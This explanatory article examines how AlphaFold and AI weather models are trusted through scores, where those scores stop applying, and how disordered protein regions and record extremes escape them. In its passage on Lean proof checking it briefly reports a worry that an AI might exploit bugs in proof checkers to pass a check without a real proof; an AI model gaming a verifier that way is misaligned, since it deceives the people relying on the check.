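# Scientific AI beyond the cases it has been scored on: protein structure and weather prediction

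## What the systems predict and how their predictions are scored

AlphaFold, a family of AI systems from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AI weather models predict the state of the atmosphere from hours to weeks ahead. Both learn mostly from large archives of past measurements, and both are trusted because researchers have repeatedly compared their predictions with measured outcomes and calculated the errors. Judging a system this way, without examining how it reaches its predictions, is called output validation. But biologists also use AlphaFold for proteins unlike any measured in a laboratory, and forecasters will need AI models in weather more extreme than any on record. How far past comparisons support such uses is disputed.

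### Proteins and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue, and a chain can have hundreds or even thousands of them. Most chains curl up into a compact shape, where residues far apart along the chain can sit side by side. This overall arrangement is the protein's fold, and many proteins share a fold with others.

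To find a protein's shape by experiment, a laboratory has to purify the protein and then, for example, scatter X-rays off a crystal of it or image frozen copies under an electron microscope. The result is an experimental structure, a set of atom positions that fits the data. Finding one structure can take months or years, whereas reading amino acid sequences off genomes has become cheap. Biologists know many millions of sequences. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, has over 200,000 entries, according to Rennie and Oliver (2025) in *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*. Even for human proteins, which are the best studied, experimental structures covered only 17% of residues when Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) counted them in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

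AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape directly from its sequence. Much of the information it uses comes from versions of the same protein in other species. Suppose residues 20 and 90 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes residue 20 bulkier may break the protein unless residue 90 shrinks, so over evolution the two tend to change together. In a table of the protein's sequences from hundreds of species, with one sequence per row and matching positions lined up, such pairs appear as columns that vary together. This table, called a multiple sequence alignment, therefore contains clues about which parts of the chain touch.

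The AlphaFold 2 network takes in the sequence, the alignment and, where they exist, a few known structures of related proteins. It builds a table with an entry for every pair of residues, and passes information back and forth between this table and the alignment through 48 layers of processing. Some of these steps work on residues three at a time, because the distances between three points must be consistent with each other for the structure to fit in space. A final stage places every residue in three dimensions, and the network then feeds its output back in to refine it. It outputs a position for each atom except hydrogen and an estimate of how reliable each part is. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the system, reports that accuracy dropped substantially when the alignment held fewer than about 30 sequences,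 and that going beyond about 100 added little. According to the paper, the network is trained to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. That structure is close to, but not quite, the shape the protein has in a living cell.

AlphaFold 3 accepts DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs, as well as proteins, and predicts the structure they form together. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the final stage with a diffusion model, a network that starts from randomly scattered atoms and removes the randomness step by step. Different random starts give different structures, so the standard procedure generates 25 and keeps the one with the system's highest confidence score. The design relies less on alignments, though accuracy still falls when an alignment contains few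 sequences.

### Scoring a predicted structure

The main test of these methods is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for structures that they are about to solve or have solved but not published, and release only the sequences. Research groups send in predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the categories they judge, then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Since these structures are not public, nobody can have trained on them. In the 2024 round, over 100 groups submitted more than 120,000 models for more than 150 targets (CASP, 2026).

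An obvious measure of the difference between two protein structures is the root mean square deviation. It is calculated by laying one structure over the other as closely as possible, measuring how far each residue is from its counterpart, and taking the square root of the average squared distance. The result is in ångströms (Å); a carbon atom is roughly 1.4 Å wide. A few badly placed residues can dominate the result. If 95 residues in a chain of 100 are 1 Å off and a loose tail of five is 20 Å off, the deviation is 4.6 Å, which suggests a poor prediction even though nearly all of the protein is right.

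The TM-score (template modelling score) deals with this by limiting what any one residue can do to the total:

$$\text{TM-score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the chain, $d_i$ is the distance between residue $i$ and its counterpart, and $d_0$ is a distance scale that grows with the length of the protein, about 3.7 Å for 100 residues. The score is the highest value that any overlay gives. A residue in exactly the right place contributes 1, and one far from it contributes almost nothing. The protein with the loose tail scores about 0.89 out of 1. According to the University of Michigan page for the scoring program, unrelated proteins score below 0.17 and pairs with generally the same fold score above 0.5.

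A third measure, the local distance difference test (LDDT), doesn't require overlaying the two structures. For each pair of atoms within 15 Å of each other in the experimental structure, it checks whether the predicted distance matches the experimental one to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If two atoms are 8.0 Å apart in the experiment and 8.7 Å apart in the prediction, the pair passes three of the four tests and earns three quarters of a point. The score is the average over all pairs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

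Computing a prediction's LDDT requires an experimental structure to compare it with. When there isn't one, AlphaFold can still estimate the score, using a small part of the network that learned during training to match the scores its predictions actually got. It gives every residue its own estimate, called pLDDT (predicted LDDT). The path of the chain is generally right where pLDDT is above 70, and where it is above 90, the side chains (the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the chain) usually point the right way too. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues compared pLDDT with the true score on 10,215 protein chains that the network had not trained on, and found a correlation of 0.73, with the line of best fit close to perfect agreement.

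### Weather models and the data behind them

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the current temperature, wind, pressure and humidity on a three-dimensional grid covering the globe. It then calculates how the atmosphere changes, minutes at a time, using the equations of atmospheric motion. It represents anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single thundercloud, with approximate formulas. The usual benchmark is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

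An AI weather model replaces the physics equations with a neural network. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours from now. Repeatedly feeding the output back in produces a ten-day forecast with a small fraction of the usual computation. The network was trained on decades of past weather to make its predictions match what happened next. The starting state still normally comes from a centre that runs a physics-based model.

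The training data also depend on a physics-based model. Observations of the past atmosphere come from stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites, with large gaps between them. ECMWF fills the gaps by running one fixed version of its physics-based model over the period since 1940 and repeatedly adjusting it towards the observations of the time. The resulting dataset, a reanalysis called ERA5, gives hourly estimates on a grid of roughly 31 km. Most global AI weather models train on ERA5, and many studies also score them against it.

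In their review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out that scoring against ERA5 can favour the AI models, because they learned to reproduce it, while scoring against the IFS's own starting states can favour the IFS. Weather stations are a more independent reference, but much of the world has few of them. An AI model that does well against ERA5 sometimes loses its advantage when scored against stations.

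### Single forecasts, ensembles and their scores

Small errors in the starting state of the atmosphere grow quickly, which makes forecasts uncertain. A single forecast, such as ECMWF's high-resolution forecast (HRES), doesn't show that uncertainty. An ensemble estimates it with a set of parallel forecasts from slightly different starting states. The IFS ensemble has about fifty of them. If 15 out of 50 predict frost on Thursday morning, the forecast chance of frost is 30%. GraphCast produces single forecasts, while GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model, produces ensembles using diffusion, the same general technique as in AlphaFold 3.

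The standard score for single forecasts is the root mean square error (RMSE). As with protein structures, it is the square root of the average squared error. If a forecast is off by 1, 1 and 4 degrees at three stations, the RMSE is √((1 + 1 + 16)/3), or about 2.4 degrees. Because the errors are squared, one large error counts for more than several small ones.

RMSE can also penalise a forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place more than one that misses the storm entirely. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls on one town and none on its neighbour, but the forecast swaps the two. The error is 10 mm in both towns, so the RMSE is 10 mm. A forecast of 5 mm for each town has an RMSE of 5 mm, and a forecast of no rain has an RMSE of 7.1 mm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the misplaced storm counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it fell. As Messori and colleagues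 note, it favours the smooth fields that AI models trained to give a single forecast tend to produce.

Ensembles need a score that takes the spread into account, and the usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble with members $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and an observed value $y$, it is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

or in words, the average distance from the members to the observed value, minus half the average distance between the members themselves. Lower is better. Suppose three members forecast 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the thermometer reads 21. The members are on average 1.67 degrees away from the reading. Half their average distance from each other is 0.89. The score is therefore 0.78 degrees. A single forecast of 20 would score 1, the plain size of its error, so here the ensemble wins. Had the thermometer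 read 20, the single forecast would have scored a perfect 0 and the ensemble 0.44. Spread pays only when the uncertainty is real. Over many forecasts, a forecaster gets the best average CRPS by stating the true probabilities, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

### Trusted for their output

AlphaFold 2 became known for its accuracy at CASP in 2020. Across 87 protein domains (parts of a chain that fold on their own), its median error along the chain was 0.96 Å, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review from Google DeepMind, describes a later comparison with 215 recent crystal structures, picked because researchers had probably been unable to solve them using a known similar structure. The median deviation was 1.0 Å,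 while two experimental structures of the same protein, crystallised in different ways, typically differ by 0.6 Å. About 20% of the predicted side chains differed substantially from the data, compared with 6% in a second experimental structure.

In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) called the prediction of single proteins "largely solved", though assemblies of several proteins remained difficult. The latest round of CASP took place in 2026, with a conference in Rome to discuss the results. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, Mao and Yang (2026) wrote that EnsembleFold, from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, took first place for single chains. EnsembleFold runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among their predictions.

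In weather prediction, GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets in 2023, where a target is one combination of variable, altitude and forecast length. GenCast then beat the IFS ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. Messori and colleagues conclude that AI models now match or beat physics-based ones on most headline scores. ECMWF runs its own AI model, AIFS, alongside the physics-based IFS. Results on extreme weather are more contested, and physics-based models still seem to be ahead on record-breaking events.

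None of this required anyone to know how the networks arrive at their answers. Jumper and colleagues reconstructed the intermediate shapes inside AlphaFold 2 and found that the structure improved from layer to layer, but biologists use the system because its predictions keep turning out to be right. A physics-based forecast has some support apart from its scores, because physicists have tested the equations of fluid motion in many settings other than weather forecasting, though the approximate formulas for clouds don't have the same support. If the scores don't apply, there is much less reason to trust an AI forecast than a physics-based one.

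People use these systems on a scale that no measurement programme could match. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers over 260 million predicted structures, more than a thousand for every entry in the Protein Data Bank.

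## What a score covers and what counts as going beyond it

A biologist who uses a structure from the AlphaFold database that no laboratory has measured is relying on AlphaFold's scores for other proteins, and has to judge whether those proteins are similar enough to this one for the scores to apply. A system's scored regime is the range of cases in which people have compared its predictions with measured outcomes often enough to estimate its error. A system may do badly inside its scored regime, but its users know roughly how large the errors are.

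### Scored cases and training data

A case can fall within the scored regime without being in the training data, the cases from which the system learned. CASP targets are new to every entrant, but after several rounds there are plenty of scores for proteins like them. The weather of 2020 was new to a model trained on 1979 to 2017, but researchers have scored such models on that whole year.

A case can also be in a model's training data but not in its evaluation. GraphCast's developers trained it to forecast precipitation using ERA5 data, but left precipitation out of their evaluation. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, also left it out because the ERA5 precipitation data have large regional biases. ERA5 covers the whole globe, but they excluded Antarctica, where some of the AI models behaved strangely,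 so their averages don't measure how well the models forecast there.

A network's score on its training data is weak evidence, because the network may have memorised the answers. It may also have memorised the answers to any test whose answers were public before training. OpenAI tested GPT-6, a general-purpose language model, on protein tasks in November 2026 and acknowledged that memory might have affected some of the benchmark results, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report.

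The scored cases are also limited to what laboratories can measure. Every CASP target is a protein whose structure researchers had solved or were about to solve. The comparison with 215 recent crystal structures covered only proteins that form crystals. The database also contains proteins that nobody has managed to crystallise, and whatever makes them hard to crystallise may also make them hard to predict.

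The range of scored cases grows when someone publishes new scores. Zhang and colleagues tested several AI models on heat, cold and wind records, so the models' errors are now published for records of the size that occurred in 2018 and 2020. Those events were more extreme than anything in 1979 to 2017 for the same place and month. A model trained on those years has therefore been scored on events beyond the range of its training data. A heatwave that beat the old record by twice the largest margin seen in 2018 and 2020 would be outside both the training range and the scored range.

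### Checking every output and scoring a sample

Some outputs don't need a track record, because people can check each one. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. Mathematicians can write proofs as code in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before it. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long.

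No AI had a track record on problems of this kind, but none was needed to accept the proof, because Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, however new its ideas. The same day, Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled, that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

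A Lean check still leaves people to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, but in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For one of these papers, on a problem open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary.

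For the Riemann hypothesis, this gap was closed in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of it more than a year before the proof existed. The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it there. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

The checking software could also be wrong. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that for years people trusted Lean's checkers partly because very few serious bugs had turned up. That record came mostly from proofs written by humans. In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in the checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an AI do so unasked. Breitner's answer was con-leche, one of the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof. It comes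 with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

A predicted protein structure has no comparable check. The only way to check it fully is to measure the protein, which is the work the prediction was supposed to save. A weather forecast can be checked when the day arrives, but that is too late for an evacuation. Anyone who acts before the measurement is relying on a track record from other cases.

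Proteins designed by AI and then tested in a laboratory fall somewhere between what a score covers and what goes beyond it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes small proteins that the company's models designed to bind to five target proteins. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates, and the company Onava made and tested 322 of them. Of these, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

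Onava measured binding for those 35 proteins, so nobody has to trust GPT-6 about it. But the tests covered only binding. As oaoage notes, specificity, stability, biological activity and safety are matters for later stages. A protein that binds its target may also bind others, or break down in the bloodstream.

The hit rate is the only guide to whether an untested 323rd design will bind. If the design came from the same process and the same mix of targets, its chance of binding would be roughly 8% to 15%, allowing for sample size. The rate for a single target could be quite different. The five targets had 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 hits. If the designs had been split equally among them, the rates would run from 28% down to under 2%, and a sixth target might fall anywhere in that range or outside it. The rate also depends on the task. When the models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, a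 small kind of antibody, 128 of 182 sequences bound, or 70%, so neither task's rate would have been a good guide to the other's.

### Four ways to leave the scored regime

A model most obviously goes beyond its score when it is given an unfamiliar input. A protein may have so few known relatives that its alignment is nearly empty, or its fold may be absent from the Protein Data Bank. A weather model may start from a pattern of winds and sea temperatures that has not occurred before. The usual measures of error still make sense for such inputs, and researchers can use new experiments or observations to score the model on them.

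The outcome may also be larger than any scored one, even when the input looks ordinary. For example, the atmosphere five days before a record heatwave may contain no record values. Such cases are hard to guard against because a forecaster cannot be certain that a day will break a record until it has. A biologist, by contrast, can count the sequences in an alignment before using a prediction. Record-breaking events are also rare at any one place, so a local forecaster may wait decades for enough of them to estimate the forecast error for them.

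People often want to know a different quantity from the one that was scored. AlphaFold's scores concern the positions of atoms, but a chemist may want to know how tightly a drug will bind, and a geneticist whether a mutation causes disease. An accurate structure helps with both questions but doesn't settle either, and more structural comparisons would not change that. Similarly, in weather, ERA5 gives one temperature for a whole grid cell, while a hospital may need the temperature on one street.

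Computed benchmarks raise the same issue in protein design. On MotifBench, which asks for proteins built around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded, against 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion. 凤凰网 notes that this evaluation was computational and still awaits experiments. In the laboratory, GPT-6.2's success rate was 10.9%, below the 19% in RFdiffusion's original paper. The two laboratory figures come from separate experiments, so they are not directly comparable, but the computed score was clearly no substitute for laboratory results.

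The remaining kind of case has no single true answer. Some stretches of protein keep changing shape. Suppose two atoms in such a stretch are 8 Å apart half the time and 13 Å apart the rest, and AlphaFold predicts 8 Å. The pair passes all four LDDT tests against a snapshot of the first arrangement and fails all four against a snapshot of the second. Both results are calculated correctly, and more snapshots would only produce more of both. To score such a prediction sensibly, someone has to decide what to compare it with, perhaps the whole set of shapes and how often each occurs.

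### Two definitions of extrapolation

Extrapolation is prediction outside the range of the data a system learned from. With one variable, that range is easy to define. If the training data run from 15 to 35 degrees, 37 degrees is outside it. With two or more variables, there are at least two reasonable definitions of the range, and they classify many cases differently.

One uses the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. It consists of every weighted average of them:

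$$\text{hull} = \Big\{\sum_i w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1\Big\}$$

Here each $x_i$ is a training point and the $w_i$ are the weights. Suppose the training data for one town consist of three days: 15 °C with a wind of 2 m/s, 35 °C with 2 m/s, and 15 °C with 12 m/s. On a graph of temperature against wind, the hull is the triangle with these days as its corners. A day with 20 °C and 5 m/s falls inside it. A day with 30 °C and 8 m/s falls outside, even though the data include a hotter day and a windier one, because no weighted average of the three days is both that hot and that windy.

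The other definition looks at each variable separately and calls a case extrapolation only if at least one variable is outside its own range. The windy 30-degree day doesn't count, since 30 is below 35 and 8 is below 12. A day at 37 °C counts under both definitions. Zhang and colleagues chose this stricter test, defining a heat record as a temperature above the highest ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The GraphCast version behind the 2020 forecasts was also trained on data from 2018 and 2019, so some of the "records" may have been lower than temperatures in its training data.

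The convex hull can identify unusual combinations of values, which seems to make it the more careful definition. But in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that it stops being informative when there are many variables, because above about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull of any dataset of realistic size.

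In a flat disc, 81% of the area is within nine tenths of the radius, but in a 100-dimensional ball only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume is, or about 0.003%. Nearly everything in the ball lies close to the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also explains. A new point there is likely to lie beyond all the old ones in some direction, even if it came from the same source.

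Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions $d$ grows, a new point becomes almost certain to fall inside the hull if there are more than $2^{d/2}/d$ training points, and almost certain to fall outside it if there are fewer. The threshold is about 18 million points at 60 dimensions and about 11 trillion at 100.

The same paper reports a similar result for real data. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, describes each image with 512 numbers. With ten of those numbers chosen at random, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30, yet networks of this type recognise images very well.

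Defining extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data doesn't work for weather. A quarter-degree global grid like the one in ERA5 has over a million points, so even a map of temperature alone has over a million dimensions. The years 1979 to 2017 contain only about 342,000 hourly maps. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that when dimensions outnumber observations, a new point will almost never be inside the hull, so computing the hull is useless. By this definition, practically every forecast GraphCast has made was an extrapolation, including its forecasts of ordinary weather.

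AI models extrapolate every day and score well, so knowing whether a case is inside or outside the hull doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones. Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that it is no indicator of how well a model will do. But the good scores come from ordinary days outside the hull. They are evidence about other days of that kind, and they don't show that the models can cope with a record heatwave.

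How far a case lies outside the hull of the training data may be more useful to know than whether it lies outside. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classifiers have to extrapolate even with 64 features, but only to a limited extent, so the test images are outside the hull but not very far from it. Engineers who use a learned model inside an optimisation problem need to keep the solution where the model is still reliable. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) notes that the hull may be too cautious a limit for this and discusses an enlarged one. How much to enlarge it depends on how quickly errors grow with distance, which geometry alone can't determine.

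Checking each variable separately also causes problems in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues counted 162,751 heat records over land in 2020 at two times of day, so an average of 222 grid cells broke their record at any one time. If a single record anywhere made the whole global map an extrapolation, most maps would probably qualify. The definition works in their study because they apply it to one variable in one cell at a time, which picks out a small group of cases that are unusual in a way people care about. Whether the models do worse on those cases still has to be measured.

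### How little rare cases change an average

A published score is usually an average over many cases. Let $e$ be the share of cases outside some range, $E_{\text{in}}$ the average error inside the range, and $E_{\text{out}}$ the average error outside it. The overall error is then

$$E = (1-e)\,E_{\text{in}} + e\,E_{\text{out}}$$

This holds for any score that averages over cases, such as mean squared error. For RMSE one takes the square root at the end.

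Heat records show how small $e$ can be. Zhang and colleagues used 244,450 land cells and two times a day, and 2020 had 366 days, which makes 732 times. Multiplying gives about 179 million combinations of cell and time. The 162,751 heat records are 0.09% of them. (This counts every cell equally, whereas the study gives less weight to the smaller cells near the poles.)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has an average squared error of 1 on ordinary cases and 16 on records, so its typical error in degrees is four times as large on records. The overall squared error is 0.9991 × 1 + 0.0009 × 16, or about 1.014. That is an increase of 1.4%, and the RMSE rises by only 0.7%, too little for a reader of the headline score to notice. To double the overall squared error, the typical error on records would have to be about 33 times the ordinary one.

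A model can even have the better average while doing much worse on records. Suppose a rival has a squared error of 1 on everything, including records. If the first model improves by 2% on ordinary cases, to 0.98, and stays at 16 on records, its overall error is about 0.994. That is lower than the rival's, though its typical error on records is still four times as large. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that extreme events contribute little to overall measures of skill.

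The share $e$ also depends on who uses the forecast. A service that issues heat warnings cares mostly about the hottest days. If one in five of its important forecasts concerned a record, the same model, with squared errors of 1 and 16, would have an average squared error of 4 on those forecasts. The published 1.014 would be correct but would still badly mislead the service. Biologists are in much the same position when they look up proteins because nobody has studied anything similar.

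Working backwards from the overall score doesn't help much. Rearranging the formula gives

$$E_{\text{out}} = \frac{E-(1-e)\,E_{\text{in}}}{e}$$

and dividing by such a small $e$ magnifies every uncertainty. Even if researchers knew the ordinary error exactly and the overall error to within 1%, their estimate of the error on records would be uncertain by about 11 in either direction. A true value of 16 could come out as anything from 5 to 27. The better course is to score the unusual cases on their own, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their 162,751 heat records sound like more than enough, but one heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring cells at once, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

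## Disordered protein regions, where no single structure is correct

Zhang and colleagues could score heat records separately because every record comes with a measured temperature. Biologists can't do the same for intrinsically disordered regions, stretches of protein that have no single stable shape under the conditions considered. In biology, an ensemble is the set of shapes that such a region moves through, together with how often each occurs. The protein really takes all these shapes, unlike the members of a weather forecasting ensemble, which are guesses about one outcome.

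Disorder is common, and many disordered regions have important functions, such as switching genes on and passing signals around the cell. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% to 50% of the residues in human proteins are disordered. *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2* (Alderson, Pritišanac and colleagues, 2023) reports 32.8%, based on a program that predicts disorder from the sequence. Laboratories have directly tested only a small part of this disorder.

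### How laboratories detect disorder

In X-ray crystallography, a stretch of protein whose shape varies from molecule to molecule blurs out, so its atoms are missing from the finished structure. The method works only if the rest of the protein is stable enough to form a crystal. Circular dichroism, which measures how a solution of the protein absorbs polarised ultraviolet light, shows roughly how much of the protein is in helices (coils) or strands (straight stretches that line up into sheets). Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) gives more detail because the signal from each atom depends on its surroundings. NMR shows that one 14-residue segment of the human protein ACTR forms a helix about 40% of the time.

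DisProt is the main database of such results. *DisProt in 2024* (Aspromonte, Nugnes and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 2,649 proteins and 10,822 pieces of evidence, which curators extracted from 3,468 articles. Entries can also record experimental conditions, such as whether a binding partner was present.

DisProt has many gaps because most experiments examine only one region of a protein. A blank therefore doesn't mean that the residue is ordered. DisProt listed only 0.7% of the protein SHANK3 as disordered until its curators began to accept author statements in papers as evidence. The figure then rose to 63.6%. Anyone who had treated the blanks as order would have marked a correct prediction of disorder as a mistake.

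### Why the usual scores don't work

The two atoms in the earlier example are 8 Å apart half the time and 13 Å apart the other half. If a program predicts this distribution exactly but has to submit one structure, its LDDT averages 50 over many snapshots, whether it submits 8 Å or 13 Å. The average distance, 10.5 Å, scores only 25 because it is always 2.5 Å off and passes only the loosest of the four tests. The program therefore can't score above 50, and a program that had found only one of the two shapes would score just as well.

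Usually there isn't even a single measured structure to compare a prediction with. Alderson and colleagues point out that laboratories don't deposit measured ensembles of disordered regions in the Protein Data Bank. The archive, which AlphaFold was trained on, does contain disordered regions that have folded, typically around a binding partner, and these give a skewed picture of what such regions look like.

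### Low confidence as a sign of disorder

Researchers can still score the simpler prediction of whether a residue is disordered. AlphaFold 2 does this well, although nobody designed it to. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues treated low pLDDT as a prediction of disorder and tested it on 178,124 residues from CAID, a recurring assessment of disorder prediction. The area under the ROC curve was 0.897, which means that a randomly chosen disordered residue has a lower pLDDT than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

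The ordered residues in this benchmark all appear in an experimental structure, so it leaves out the doubtful cases. In the third round of CAID, the same rule removed 38% of all residues (Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues, 2025, *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3*). That round used proteins whose disorder annotations were not available when the methods were developed. AlphaFold 2's pLDDT came 11th and AlphaFold 3's came 13th. The assessors noticed that AlphaFold 3 often gave higher confidence to regions where AlphaFold 2 had been unsure, which may explain its lower rank. On a second benchmark, which counts residues without a DisProt annotation as ordered, neither was in the top ten.

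The agreement is much looser for whole proteins. Aspromonte and colleagues took each of 2,356 proteins and compared the share that DisProt lists as disordered with the share that falls below a pLDDT cutoff. The correlation was 0.42 at best. Some of the disagreement comes from gaps in DisProt and from proteins that are disordered on their own but fold under other conditions.

Low pLDDT also has causes other than disorder: the alignment may contain too few related sequences, or the region may have a stable structure only in a complex with other chains. Piovesan, Monzon and Tosatto (2022), in *Intrinsic protein disorder and conditional folding in AlphaFoldDB*, found that the lowest pLDDT values were not especially reliable signs of disorder. They got better results by ignoring pLDDT and calculating how exposed each part of the predicted structure would be to water. In the 2025 round, this measure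 scored 0.950, close to the winner's 0.955.

When pLDDT correctly flags a region as disordered, a biologist knows to distrust the coordinates but still doesn't know what the region is like. Of two regions with a pLDDT of 35, one might stay fairly compact and the other stretch out, and such differences affect what they do in the cell. A biologist also couldn't tell from pLDDT that the segment in ACTR is a helix 40% of the time.

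### What AlphaFold 2 draws where it is unsure

AlphaFold 2 outputs coordinates for every residue, including those for which it has almost no information. In *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the regions with pLDDT below 70 by packing (how many contacts a residue's atoms make with other parts of the protein) and by whether the bond angles and other local geometry are possible for a real protein.

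Low-confidence regions with good packing and normal geometry are called "near-predictive", and some of them are mostly right. For example, two parts of eIF3, a large human complex, had low and very low pLDDT but matched an experimental structure well. There are few such checks, though. Williams and colleagues found 551 predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but only 35 of those proteins had an experimental structure covering much of the low-confidence part.

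"Pseudostructure" has plausible geometry but hardly any packing. It contains stretched helices without the hydrogen bonds that would hold them together, and single, unpaired strands. In a viewer it can look like ordinary protein structure. In preliminary tests, AlphaFold 2 tended to produce pseudostructure when given nonsense sequences.

The last main type is "barbed wire", wide loops that touch nothing and are full of impossible bond angles. Williams and colleagues argue that it shouldn't count even as one member of an ensemble, because no real chain could take that shape. They suspect it is what AlphaFold 2 outputs when it has made no prediction. Barbed wire is fairly harmless because it is easy to recognise and a cutoff at a pLDDT of 50 removes most of it. Pseudostructure occurs across the whole pLDDT range from 20 to 70, so no cutoff separates it from near-predictive regions. These categories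 describe AlphaFold 2's output and apply only partly to AlphaFold 3's.

### Confident structure where experiments found disorder

Discarding every residue with a pLDDT below 70 still leaves some disordered residues in the predicted structure. In human proteins, nearly 30% of the residues that DisProt lists as disordered have a pLDDT of 70 or more, according to Alderson and colleagues.

AlphaFold 3 has a similar problem because its diffusion model can make a disordered region look folded. According to *Spliceosomal Sm core assembly*, a study that used the system, its developers greatly reduced this tendency with extra training on disordered proteins. In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) tested what remained on 72 DisProt proteins, each more than 75% disordered and with a known role in a biological process. They ran each protein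 with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting point. The server chose one seed, and the others were 5 and 1234567890. Each run gave five structures, for a total of 15 per protein. They called a residue ordered if its pLDDT was above 70 and disordered if it was below. The choice of seed made little difference.

The predictions agreed with DisProt on 68% of residues. Another 10% were residues that AlphaFold 3 predicted confidently but that DisProt lists as disordered, though able to change structure in some circumstances. Gopalan and Narayanan classed these as "context-driven" disagreements and the remaining 22% as hallucinations.

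The 22% is a share of all residues in the 72 proteins, not just the disordered ones, and it combines two opposite errors, confident structure where DisProt shows disorder and low confidence where DisProt shows order. The paper doesn't report how much each error contributes or how it treated residues that DisProt leaves blank. If it counted them as ordered, some of the "hallucinations" may be disorder that AlphaFold 3 flagged correctly. Up to a quarter of each protein lies outside the disordered regions, so on the arithmetic alone, low confidence where DisProt shows order could make up most of the 22%.

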